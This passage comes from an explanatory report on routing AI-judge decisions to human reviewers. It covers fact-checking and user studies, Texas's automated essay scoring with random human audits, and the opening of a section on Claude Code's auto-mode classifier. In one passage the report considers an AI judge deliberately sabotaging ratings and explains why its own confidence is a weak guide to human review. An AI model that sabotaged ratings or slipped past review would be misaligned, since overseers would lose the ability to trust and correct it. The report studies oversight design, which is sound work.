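When people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, their overall accuracy barely changed, but their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The size of this drop is uncertain because Shi and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to the conditions and Sonnet had no web search when it wrote the answers, but its direction matches the fact-checking results.

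Theory also gives a reason not to expect easy gains. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg proved that even if both judges are perfectly calibrated, any fixed rule for combining their probabilities into a yes-or-no verdict will sometimes do worse than the less accurate judge, unless it nearly always follows the same judge. A routing rule must also use information about where each judge fails, which Jain and colleagues found can change within a few waves of ratings.

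### Why keep people involved at all?

Jain and colleagues expect AI judges to go on improving, and they give three reasons for keeping people involved anyway.

One argument is that people may keep some abilities that AI lacks. An AI that is better on average can still be worse on certain cases, and a team whose members have different weaknesses should be harder to fool. The experiment supports the first claim, since people were worse than the AI overall but better on 280 sentences. But if the AI had got about 30 more of those sentences right, it would have matched the first wave's majority, and routing would have added nothing. Gemini's result on web searches suggests that AI may soon reach that point in fact-checking. The experiment didn't test whether a mixed team is harder to fool, because nobody in it was trying to deceive the AI or the people.

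Another reason to consult people is that their values change, and they are by definition the authority on what they want. An AI may predict their preferences well in familiar situations and still need to ask in new ones. This argument is persuasive, but a fact-checking experiment can't test it, because the sentences being checked have correct answers regardless of what people want. The argument also doesn't justify asking only when the AI is unsure, since the AI can be confidently wrong about people's preferences.

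The third reason is that a capable AI judge might deliberately sabotage the ratings, and society has long experience of guarding against dishonest people but very little with dishonest AI. If this is the worry, the judge's confidence is a poor basis for deciding which cases go to humans, because it comes from the same AI that might be dishonest. The fact-checking judge had no reason to hide anything, and more than half its errors still went unflagged. The evidence display has a milder form of the same weakness, because the AI chose the quotes, although a program checked that every quote was genuine.

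A reader commenting on Bridgers, Jain and colleagues' post *Human-AI Complementarity*, which presents the same research, objects that human control in the physical world is easier to manipulate than control built into the AI's own reasoning. The over-reliance results partly support this, because a plausible explanation was enough to steer people away from correct answers they would have reached alone. But control built into the AI depends on someone having given it the right reasoning, and checking that would also take some form of outside review.

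Jain and colleagues also argue that if AI alone consistently does better than people and AI together, there is little reason to keep people in most decisions. That follows if people are there to raise accuracy, but not if they are there to notice when the AI goes wrong. A less accurate reviewer can sometimes notice the AI's errors, and having that check may be worth some loss of accuracy.

In this experiment, the people with the most influence over the AI were the trained raters who wrote the examples it learned from and the others who supplied the labels that exposed its errors. Crowd workers reviewed its uncertain cases, and the researchers used their verdicts to help choose a threshold, but not to retrain the judge. Jain and colleagues expect that people will still train and evaluate AI judges even if they stop rating cases themselves. For training and evaluation, a few hundred randomly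 chosen unflagged sentences, checked by trained raters, would be more useful than a longer queue of uncertain ones. At the error rate found here, the AI would have misjudged about 23 of every 300 unflagged sentences.

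## Three user studies: how people judge the cases an AI passes to them

Learning to defer treats the reviewer's chance of being right, $h(x)$, as depending only on the person and the case. Developers usually estimate it from labels that people gave without AI, then assume those people would do equally well if an AI sent them the same cases. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, $h(x)$ changed with practice and with what the screen showed. Three other studies tested whether people also judge a case differently because of how it reached them.

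If they do, a developer needs to know $h(x; q, m)$, where $q$ is the mix of cases in the queue and $m$ is the message that comes with the case. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) varied the mix. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) varied the message. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) hid some of an AI's predictions from clinicians and told them so.

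### Rare classes crowd the queue

A classifier trained on few examples of a class tends to be less confident on cases from that class, so it defers more of them. Pesenti and colleagues measured this with three deferral methods. One defers when the classifier's top probability is low, another compares the classifier's confidence with an estimate of human error, and the third trains the classifier and the deferral score together.

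In a collection of chest X-rays, 3.2% of the training images showed pneumothorax, which is air around a lung that can make it collapse. When the methods deferred 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with pneumothorax. If pneumothorax were as rare in use as in training, about 12% to 16% of the deferred images would show it, which is four to five times its usual share, but most would still not.

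The effect was larger on a set of 25,000 tweets that people had sorted into hate speech, other offensive language and neither. As the researchers retrained the system with fewer and fewer examples of the most common class, that class's share of the deferred tweets rose from about half to about 90% with all three methods. On pictures of galaxies, two methods produced a similar rise, while with the third the share rose only from 46% to 67%.

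A moderation team could run into this if a type of post was rare in the training data but later became common. The AI judge would be uncertain about most of these posts, so they would make up nearly all the cases reviewers see.

### When nine in ten cases have the same answer

Pesenti and colleagues then showed 150 pictures of galaxies to each of 226 people recruited online. Participants said whether each galaxy was smooth or had visible structure, such as spiral arms. They all read that an AI had passed these images to them because it judged that involving a person was safer. None of them learned how many galaxies of each kind to expect, or whether their answers were right.

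The researchers randomly assigned people to three queues, all drawn from the same pool of 135 smooth and 135 non-smooth galaxies. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the overall accuracies.

| Queue | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 smooth, 75 non-smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 135 smooth, 15 non-smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
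| 15 smooth, 135 non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

People did worst on whichever kind of image made up 90% of their queue, so their overall accuracy fell by nine or ten points.

They had not become much worse at telling the galaxies apart, however. If both kinds count equally, the averages are 75%, 74% and 72%. Signal detection theory separates the two things that could have changed. Sensitivity measures how well a person distinguishes the classes:

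$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Here $z$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A hit is a non-smooth galaxy that the person calls non-smooth, and a false alarm is a smooth one that they call non-smooth. Calculated from the average accuracies, $d'$ is about 1.4 in the balanced queue, 1.4 in the mostly smooth one and 1.2 in the mostly non-smooth one. The threshold, or how much evidence people needed before giving each answer, changed more than $d'$ did.

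In the mostly smooth queue, the average participant answered "non-smooth" about 64 times, although only 15 of the images were non-smooth. About 51 of those 64 answers were wrong.

### Expecting a mix of answers

The galaxy participants reported the rare kind far too often, which is the reverse of what the well-known prevalence effect would predict. In that effect, people miss a target, such as a weapon in luggage, more often when it is rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity but made people much more reluctant to report a target.

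Pesenti and colleagues therefore favour the test-taker's effect, which comes from research on multiple-choice exams. A student who has answered "B" five times in a row expects the correct answers to be more mixed, starts to doubt the pattern, and changes a correct answer. Someone who has called ten galaxies smooth may likewise feel that a non-smooth one is due.

To look for this, the researchers examined the images on which a participant switched from one answer to the other. In the lopsided queues, each extra identical answer before the switch lowered the odds that the switch was correct by about 5% to 8%. The balanced queue showed no such decline. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory and not conclusive.

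It is also weaker evidence than it first appears. In a mostly smooth queue, a switch to "non-smooth" is usually wrong and a switch back to "smooth" is usually right. Longer runs are more likely to be runs of "smooth", so the switches that end them are more likely to be wrong. At the study's average rates, someone who judged every image separately and never thought about runs would be right on about 64% of switches after a single answer and 43% after five identical answers. The analysis did not separate the two directions of switching, so it can't be used to distinguish this person from one who is worried about the pattern.

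Another explanation fits the accuracies at least as well. People's idea of a category may widen when examples of it become rare, whether or not they think about runs of answers. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began calling purple dots blue. In another experiment, people reviewed 240 written research proposals and rejected more of the ambiguous ones when unethical proposals became rare.

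Feedback seems to determine whether people widen or narrow a category when examples of it become rarer. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) cut the share of blue dots from half to a tenth. People became more reluctant to say "blue" when they learned after each dot whether they had been right, but the same people said it more readily without feedback. Pesenti and colleagues gave no feedback, so this work would predict a widening category in their study.

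Reviewers of flagged cases seldom get feedback either. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of identity checks, points out that a human screener would be unnecessary if the right answer were already known.

The effect may be weaker for professionals on realistic material. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) had 25 novices and 21 medical professionals look for abnormal white blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. When the share of these cells fell from half to a fifth, both groups became more reluctant to report them if they were given feedback, but the change was smaller among professionals. Without feedback, neither group's threshold for reporting the cells changed reliably.

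### Clinicians and "the model defers to you"

Jabbour and colleagues studied 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. Each clinician read nine written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem that can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of them. For each case, the clinicians rated how likely each of the three causes was and chose treatments.

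Clinicians judged the first three cases without AI. In the other six, an AI model scored the likelihood of each cause. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. The researchers chose 28 scores to hide, on which the model was right only 10% of the time. Clinicians who would see the message first had to answer a question correctly to show they understood that it meant no opinion either way.

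The table covers only the judgments that those 28 scores were about. The missed shares are out of the patients who had the condition or needed the treatment, and the unneeded shares are out of those who did not.

| | No AI | Wrong score shown | Score hidden, with message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Unneeded diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
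| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

(The paper's abstract gives accuracies of 66%, 56% and 64%, which follow the same pattern as the diagnoses.)

Hiding the bad scores looks almost completely successful when judged by diagnostic accuracy alone, but the clinicians made different mistakes than they did without AI. They diagnosed fewer conditions that patients did not have and missed more conditions that patients did have. Missed diagnoses rose by 18% in relative terms and missed treatments by 35%, although only the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

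Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message as a hint that the condition was absent, despite the comprehension question. The causes with visible scores may also have come to mind more easily than the one whose score was hidden. The design can't separate these two explanations, because no group had scores hidden without a message. Every clinician also did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could account for part of the difference.

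The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used a decision-support tool before, compared with 2 points among those who had. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians, so experience with these tools may not explain it.

Hiding scores would probably help less in a real pipeline. The researchers knew which scores were wrong and could hide only those, whereas a confidence-based rule would also hide many correct ones. Their perfect selection doesn't explain the extra misses, though, since these clinicians never saw the hidden scores.

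### Four messages about wildlife photographs

Bondi and colleagues used photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Most of the photographs contain no animal because heat or wind set off the camera. An AI filtered out the empty ones and deferred about 1% of images to people. The researchers estimated that this would cut the human work from about 302 hours a month to 3.

The AI was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred, so the cases it was unsure about were much harder for it. Yet only about 550 of its roughly 3,800 errors, or one in seven, were in the deferred images. The rest were spread too thinly among the images it kept for the rule to catch.

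In the experiment, 198 people recruited online each looked at 80 deferred images and said whether an animal was present. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on exactly half. Every participant saw 20 images with each of four messages. The right-hand column is calculated from the averages the researchers report.

| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
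| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% | about 59% |

People were more accurate when told that the AI had deferred, but less accurate when shown its prediction. Bondi and colleagues think the notice led people to expect a hard image and concentrate more, but they did not record how long people spent. Participants also did not know that the AI had deferred on every image, so they may have assumed that it found the images without a notice easy, which would exaggerate the benefit of the notice.

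Compared with no message, showing only the AI's prediction lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 points on images the AI got wrong and raised it by 5.1 points on images it got right. Without a message, people already agreed with the AI on about 70% of the images it got right, so the prediction could improve few of their answers. They agreed with it on only 45% of the images it got wrong, so the prediction could mislead them on more.

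Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better when they knew the AI had deferred. But Bondi and colleagues don't expect this particular pattern to hold for other datasets or other kinds of users.

### Why the message helped in one study and not the other

The notice of deferral raised accuracy on the photographs, but in the hospital cases clinicians missed more conditions when they saw the notice. One difference is that the notice on a photograph covered the whole decision, while the clinicians saw it beside the AI's scores for other possible causes of the same illness. They could have mistaken the missing score for a low one.

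The other difference is whether the researchers counted the two kinds of error separately. Bondi and colleagues report only overall accuracy, without separating missed animals from reports of animals that weren't there, so their figures can't show whether people became more inclined to say "no animal" on deferred images. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was almost the same with hidden scores as without AI, and the shift appeared only when the researchers separated the two kinds of error.

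The galaxy study suggests that telling people that an AI passed them the cases is not enough to correct for a set that is mostly of one kind. All the participants knew that the AI had passed them the images, but those whose images were 90% one kind still did about ten points worse than those with an even mix.

That is enough to turn a good routing rule into a bad one. Suppose an AI judge is right on 70% of the cases it flags, and tests on a balanced sample show that reviewers are right on 75%. Sending them 150 flagged cases should add about seven correct verdicts. But if the actual queue is unbalanced and their accuracy drops to 65%, sending them the cases loses about seven. A developer can't fix this by estimating $h(x)$ once, because the routing rule affects the mix of cases in the queue, which in turn affects $h(x)$.

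### From galaxies to chatbot answers

None of the three studies used text written by a language model, and two of them used pictures that people can judge at a glance. Someone reviewing a chatbot's answer can take several minutes, look up facts and reread the criteria, so expectations about the queue should influence them less. But the effect also appeared when Levari and colleagues used written research proposals, so written material doesn't remove it entirely. The galaxy task took only about ten minutes, too short to reveal the fatigue that can set in when people approve an AI's requests all day.

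The galaxy study is most relevant to queues in which one verdict is nearly always correct. Suppose an AI judge flags 500 chatbot answers as possibly harmful and 450 of them are harmless. If reviewers get no feedback and behave like the galaxy participants, they will call many harmless answers harmful. That wastes effort and may annoy users, but the reviewers would still find most of the harmful answers. If they instead learn from feedback that most flags are false alarms, the prevalence effect predicts that they will miss more of the harmful answers, which is a worse error for overseeing the judge than calling harmless answers harmful.

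The clinicians in the study were in a similar position to someone reviewing the marks of an AI judge that scores an answer on several criteria and abstains on one. A reviewer who sees high marks for accuracy and tone but a blank for safety might take the blank to mean "no problem found". This is a guess, because nobody in the study was marking text, but a developer could easily test it.

Of the three studies, Bondi and colleagues' experiment has the setup most similar to an AI judge that approves or rejects whole answers. Its finding about displayed predictions is the result most likely to carry over to AI judges, because it agrees with the over-reliance found in the fact-checking experiment, which did use material from a chatbot.

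### Hiding verdicts, mixing queues and telling reviewers

Hiding the AI's verdict is the best supported of the available remedies, at least for flagged cases. Clinicians and photograph reviewers both did better when they didn't see a prediction that was often wrong. But seeing the scores that the hospital model usually got right raised clinicians' accuracy on treatments from 76% to 81%, and hiding every score would lose that gain. When a case has several criteria, hiding all the AI's scores may be safer than hiding only some and leaving a conspicuous gap, but none of these studies compared the two.

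Mixing ordinary cases into the queue, a natural response to the galaxy results, helps only if the queue's rarer answer is more common in those cases than in the queue. With the chest X-rays, adding 100 random images to 100 deferred ones would lower the share with pneumothorax from about 15% to 9%, making the queue even more lopsided. Pesenti and colleagues did not test mixing; they compared queues of deferred images with different proportions.

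Deliberately balancing the queue requires a supply of cases with known answers and more of the reviewers' time. A queue with 135 cases of one kind and 15 of the other needs 120 extra cases to become even, which is 80% more work. Random unflagged cases can provide a random audit of the judge even if they don't balance the queue. For the audit to work, reviewers must not be able to tell which cases the judge flagged, so they can't be given the notice that helped with the photographs.

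Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the queue may be uneven. This would be easy, but there is reason to doubt it would work. Levari and colleagues told some participants that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and told others to keep their idea of blue constant, offering some of them money to do so. People's idea of blue widened anyway. Giving reviewers the actual proportions might make them overcorrect. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe cite an experiment in which both novices and experts became more reluctant to report abnormal cells once they knew how rare these were.

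A team can check any remedy by planting cases with known answers in the live queue and counting misses and false alarms separately. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts of searches with many targets, plus feedback, made people more willing to report targets in the long stretches that followed. Giving reviewers feedback on planted cases could therefore shift the threshold the team is trying to measure, so a team that only wants to measure it should withhold the answers until the batch is finished.

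## Texas school tests: an engine scores every essay and people rescore about a quarter

Since December 2023, Texas has combined confidence-based routing with a random audit in its state school tests. Students take the tests, called STAAR (State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness), from third grade to high school. High school results can count towards graduation, and the state uses the scores to grade schools from A to F. An automated engine scores every written answer in English, and people then rescore a minority of them. Only people score the Spanish versions.

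The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* gives the fullest account of the system and covers the reading and language arts tests of April 2024. The engine scored all 9,690,388 answers, and people also scored 28.2% of them. The rest kept the engine's score.

### From answer to score

The engine is narrower than a chatbot. It measures features of an answer's meaning and of its writing, such as grammar, spelling and sentence variety. It learns from answers that people have scored to predict the score a person would give. Each test has a one-point short question, a two-point short question and a ten-point essay. Six of the essay's points are for ideas and four are for conventions, such as spelling and grammar.

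An answer passes through four steps:

1. Fixed rules give a zero to blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", answers written mostly in Spanish, and essays of eight words or fewer. They also give a zero to essays when at least 80% of the text matches the test's own wording. No person reviews these zeros.
2. About 10% of the remaining answers go to people at random.
3. Unusual answers go to expert scorers. An answer might use many words the engine has never seen, or the two models inside the engine might give it very different scores.
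4. A separate model estimates how likely the engine's score is to match a person's, and the lowest tenth go to people.

| Route | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Unusual answer | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| Engine's score stands | 6,952,864 | 71.8% |

The low-confidence share is well above a tenth because the agency used two versions of the engine, an original and a retrained one. Each flagged the tenth of essays it scored with the least confidence, and the two sets only partly overlapped.

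Human scorers do not see the engine's score, so they can't over-rely on it. Their score is final, however the answer reached them. Two people read every essay that reaches human scorers, and a second person reads about a quarter of the short answers.

The agency also retrains the engine on the scores people gave to randomly chosen answers, then has the new version rescore everything. The plan was to do this during testing, but in 2024 it happened a few days after testing closed. The retraining used 29% of the short answers and 17% of the essays in the random sample, because people had not finished scoring the rest. Two human readers had agreed on the scores for most of the answers used, so the engine learned from a somewhat easier set than the full sample.

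### The zeros outside the audit

The fixed rules run before the random draw, so the audit never covers the zeros they give. In spring 2024, the rules gave zeros to 10% of all essays (roughly 440,000, calculated from the agency's percentages) and to nearly 16% of third-grade essays.

Most of these scores are probably right, since an eight-word response is too short to be an essay. The rule about copying is less certain. If a student writes 400 words and quotes 320 of them from the passage, a person might still give the other 80 a point or two.

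The Texas Education Agency suggests it could stop sending answers flagged for unfamiliar words to human reviewers and let the engine settle them, because people gave a zero to between 97% and 100% of these answers. The lowest figure was for ideas in third-grade essays, where 3% of the 1,868 flagged essays earned points. Without a human reader, about 56 children would have lost those points.

### The same questions in two samples

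The agency measures how well the engine matches people in two main ways. Exact agreement is the share of answers that get the same score from both. Quadratic weighted kappa also takes account of chance and of the size of each disagreement:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of answers to which the engine gave $i$ points and a person gave $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the engine's scores and the person's were paired at random. A two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. As with Cohen's kappa, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

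The table shows the agency's results, averaged over the eight questions of each kind. An essay's score is the sum of two readers' marks, so there is no second human total to compare it with.

| | Random sample: engine and person | Random sample: two people | Low confidence: engine and person | Low confidence: two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-point answers, exact agreement | 95.7% | 93.9% | 84.7% | 88.5% |
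| One-point answers, kappa | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Two-point answers, exact agreement | 78.5% | 75.8% | 60.4% | 69.4% |
| Two-point answers, kappa | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Essay ideas, exact agreement | 53.8% | | 38.4% | |
| Essay ideas, kappa | 0.88 | | 0.66 | |

Exact agreement on essays is low but kappa is high because most disagreements are by a single point on a scale from 0 to 6. In the random sample, the engine and the human readers differed by two or more points on about 10% of essays.

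In the random sample, the engine matched people slightly more often than two people matched each other. On low-confidence answers, it matched people less often than they matched each other. The confidence score therefore picks out answers on which a second person predicts the human score better than the engine does. The comparison favours the engine a little, because an expert had settled some of the human scores it was compared with. About a quarter of the short answers in the random sample had also been used to retrain it.

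Kappa fell partly because low-confidence answers tend to have middling scores. When scores are bunched together, the same differences between scorers produce a lower kappa, even if the scoring is no worse. This is one reason the kappa between two people fell too.

The low-confidence sample can expose errors that cancel out in the random one. On the seventh-grade two-point question, the engine and the human scorers both averaged 1.22 points in the random sample. On low-confidence answers to the same question, the human scorers averaged 1.29 and the engine 1.07. Without human review, students with low-confidence answers would have lost about a fifth of a point on average, while others would have gained.

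Only the random sample shows how often the engine differs from people when it is confident. On two-point questions, about a fifth of the answers the engine could score were low-confidence. The engine differed from people on 39.6% of those and on 21.5% of the random sample, which includes both confident and low-confidence answers. It must therefore have differed on about 17% of the confident answers.

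This means the low-confidence rule picked out about 37% of the engine's disagreements with people on two-point questions and about 63% on one-point questions. By the same calculation, the engine's score was final for about 380,000 answers to two-point questions that a person would have scored differently. Not all of these are engine mistakes, since two people would probably have disagreed with each other on even more of the answers the engine scored confidently.

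Texas has people review about one in ten answers at random, whereas Christiano's proposal would have a person review one decision in 100,000. The Texas sample includes at least 33,000 answers to each short question, enough to measure agreement between the engine and the reviewers to within about half a percentage point. The reviewers have trained for the task and passed a qualifying test, unlike the crowd workers in Google DeepMind's experiment.

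### Results by student group

A sample this large also lets the agency check the engine separately for girls, boys, Black, Latino and White students, students from poorer families, and emergent bilingual students, who are still learning English. Exact agreement on short answers hardly varied between groups, ranging from 95.4% to 95.8% on one-point questions and from 78.1% to 78.8% on two-point questions. On essay ideas, it ranged from 50.8% for White students to 57.3% for emergent bilingual students, with kappa between 0.87 and 0.89 for every group. The engine's average scores were also close to people's in each group.

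For short answers, the agency allows the engine's rate of agreement with people to be at most 5.25 percentage points below the rate at which two people agree with each other. On one tenth-grade question, the gap exceeded that limit for two groups, boys (5.5 points) and emergent bilingual students (5.8 points).

These comparisons exclude the automatic zeros, so they can't show whether the fixed rules on very short answers and answers in Spanish hurt students still learning English more than other students.

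### A cutoff set by the budget

"Trust or Escalate" sets its confidence threshold according to how often the judge disagrees with people, while Texas uses a percentile. The Texas engine flags the tenth of answers it is least confident about, whether it is wrong on 5% of them or 50%. If a retrained engine were twice as bad at every question, it would still flag about a tenth, so the change could be detected only from the scores people gave, not from the number of answers waiting for them.

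The same percentile cutoff can work badly across different questions. On a ninth-grade one-point question, people rescored 75,321 low-confidence answers, and the engine had already given the same score to 95.1% of them. On a fourth-grade two-point question, by the calculation above, the engine differed from people on about 24% of the answers it was confident about, and its score was final for nearly all of them. Moving some human time from the ninth-grade question to the fourth-grade one would have changed more scores, but not always improved them, because two people disagreed with each other on 32% of the fourth-grade answers.

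In *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the Texas Education Agency committed in advance to sending at least 25% of answers to people. The 2024 report discusses letting only the retrained engine flag answers, which would send fewer to people. To get back to 25%, it suggests raising the confidence cutoff or enlarging the random sample. Raising the cutoff would usually improve scoring more, since disagreements are more common among low-confidence answers. A larger random sample would add little to oversight because the current one is already precise, unless the agency extended it to the automatic zeros.

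### Fewer scorers and more zeros

Money was the main reason for the change. A 2023 redesign gave the tests six to seven times as many written questions. The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024 that the agency had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers the year before and would now need fewer than 2,000, saving $15 million to $20 million a year. The agency later gave The Austin Chronicle different figures, a cut of almost 10,000 from about 15,000 scorers and a net saving of about $9.8 million.

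School districts soon complained about the number of zeros. According to *STAAR test scores are low as we all knew they would be*, an article by the teachers' union Texas AFT, about eight in ten written answers on the tenth-grade English test got a zero in December 2023. The previous spring, when people scored everything, about a quarter did. The Dallas superintendent told NBC DFW that 45% to 50% of the district's students were getting zeros, depending on the grade.

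The agency gave two explanations. Most students who take the test in December are retaking it after a low score, so they are weaker writers on average. The redesign had also changed the rules so that a weak answer could get a zero, while in December 2022 only a missing answer did. The new rules can't explain the gap between spring and December 2023, because both tests came after the redesign. The mix of students might, but the superintendent of Lewisville, where some high school students first take the test in December, said zeros had risen sharply there too.

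A fairer comparison has the engine and people score the same answers. The agency did this before launch with answers from spring 2023, and the engine met the agency's criteria, according to ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a leaflet from a regional service centre for schools. The random sample from spring 2024 repeats the comparison on a live exam. When scoring ideas, people gave zeros to 29% of essays on average and the engine to 25%, and the engine gave fewer zeros on all eight essay questions. This is good evidence that the engine's own scoring did not produce extra zeros that spring, but it doesn't cover the automatic zeros or the retakers of December 2023.

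The complaint has continued. Cave (2026), in *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8*, an article for a teachers' association, reports that about half of third graders scored zero on the spring 2026 essay and none scored 9 or 10 out of 10. Cave suspects the question, the scoring guide or the use of AI. High marks were rare but not absent in the spring 2024 sample, where the engine and people each gave about 6% of third graders at least 5 of the 6 points for ideas. Comparing human and engine scores on the 2026 essay would help distinguish between the three possible causes.

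Other critics worry about originality. A former scorer told The Austin Chronicle that a fantasy story could once earn full credit, and doubted that a machine could judge one. The agency's checks compare average scores by question and by student group, so an engine that marked down unusual essays could still pass if such essays were rare. The human scorers it has to match also follow the same scoring guide.

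David DeMatthews, a professor of education policy at the University of Texas, worried more about what happens once the system becomes routine. "People stop checking," he said. The agency told the newspaper that it compares the engine with human scorers throughout testing and, if the engine falls short, pauses scoring, retrains the engine and rescores every affected answer.

### When districts ask for a rescore

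A parent or district can ask for a person to rescore a test. The score cannot fall, and the agency charges $50 if it stays the same. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) gives most of the counts in the table, and the Fort Worth Star-Telegram gives those for Arlington.

| Requests | Submitted | Share that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | more than 4,600 answers | about 43% |
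| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 tests | 35% |
| Dallas third grade, 2025 | about 450 tests | 85% |
| Alpine, 2025 | 79 tests | about 37% |
| Arlington, grades 3 to 8 | | 25% |
| Arlington, high school | | 16% |
| All of Texas, 2025 (reviews still under way) | about 21,600 tests | 28% |

At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 rescored tests received higher scores. Seven students went from failing to passing in English, and some of them no longer had to take a remedial class. In Arlington, rescoring raised the results of 38 schools, some by a whole letter grade, according to The Austin Chronicle.

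These percentages are not error rates, because districts choose tests whose scores look too low and only increases count. The agency says raised scores are a small fraction of the total, since students took more than three million reading tests that year. It also says the requests cover tests scored by people as well as by the engine, and that the increases reflect how much judgments of writing vary.

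The 2024 random sample supports much of this. The engine and people gave different scores for ideas on 46% of essays. If people gave the higher score in about half of those cases, rescoring that could only raise scores would raise about 23% of randomly chosen essays. The statewide figure of 28%, for tests that districts deliberately chose, is not much higher.

The third-grade results are harder to explain. About 70% of third-grade rescore requests across the state raised the score, and in nearly 40% of the Dallas cases it rose by four or more points out of ten. In the 2024 sample, the engine and human scorers were two or more points apart on ideas for only 7% of third-grade essays. The 2025 test had a different question, and Dallas may have chosen its cases well, but ordinary disagreement between readers would seldom produce increases that large. If the engine did score the 2025 third-grade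 essays too low, its average in the random sample should be clearly lower than the human average.

A smaller sign of trouble appeared in 2024, when people gave full marks for conventions to 16% of third-grade essays in the random sample and the engine gave them to 9%. The difference in average scores was within the agency's limit.

In July 2025 a Texas court ruled against a group of districts that had sued over the scoring. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore shows whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right. That is true of a single essay, but having two people read each of thousands of randomly drawn essays would show whether the engine consistently scores higher or lower than people do.

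Requests for rescoring also depend on who can afford them. If the Dallas district paid $50 for every test in its 2025 batch whose score didn't change, it spent about $176,000. The high school's principal said parents there, most of whom have low incomes, were unlikely to risk the fee themselves.

In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that a manual review had raised the scores of about 27,200 students. The answers were single words, numbers and short phrases scored by a different system, so these corrections don't count against the essay engine.

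### Automatic rescoring near the line

The Texas Legislature added a new route to human scorers in House Bill 8, passed in 2025. The Texas Education Agency must rescore a student's writing for free if one more point would lift the student to the next performance level. The requirement applies to a new test that starts in the 2027–28 school year, but the agency began two years early, in December 2025, and people do the rescoring by hand, according to its *Spring 2026 House Bill 8 Assessment Updates* (2026). The agency also gave districts a report comparing the old and new essay scores from that first round, according to its January bulletin (2026).

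This route ignores the engine's confidence, so it can catch errors the engine made with high confidence where a single point matters most. Families don't have to pay for the rescore or know that they can ask for one. But the rule misses larger errors. If an essay deserved four more points and the student is three points short of the next level, the rule won't send it to a person. It also leaves out students whom a generous score put just above the cutoff.

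The new test will replace STAAR after spring 2027 in grades 3 to 8 and after December 2027 in high school. It drops the short written answers, reduces the essay from ten points to six, and gives zeros only to blank or nonsense responses. Taken literally, that rule would end the automatic zeros for brief or copied essays that make sense. Students will write the end-of-year essay in early April and answer the other questions in May. Results are due within 48 hours after testing closes. People should therefore have several weeks to score essays, and perhaps to retrain the engine, before the results go out.

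## Claude Code's auto mode: a classifier approves actions and people see what it blocks

Texas can hold back a student's score for weeks while people check it, but a coding agent's actions can't be held that long, because it may take hundreds in a day and each one depends on the last. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits a software project's files, runs commands on the developer's computer and sends requests over the internet.

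At first, Claude Code asked its user to approve every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from Anthropic, reports that users accepted 93% of the requests. The company blames approval fatigue, because people who have to approve too many things stop paying close attention to them. Other users switched off permission checks altogether, and by the summer of 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started that way, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

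In auto mode, a classifier handles most of these approvals. The classifier is a second AI model that reviews an action before it runs. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026. It became the default on 14 August for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting.

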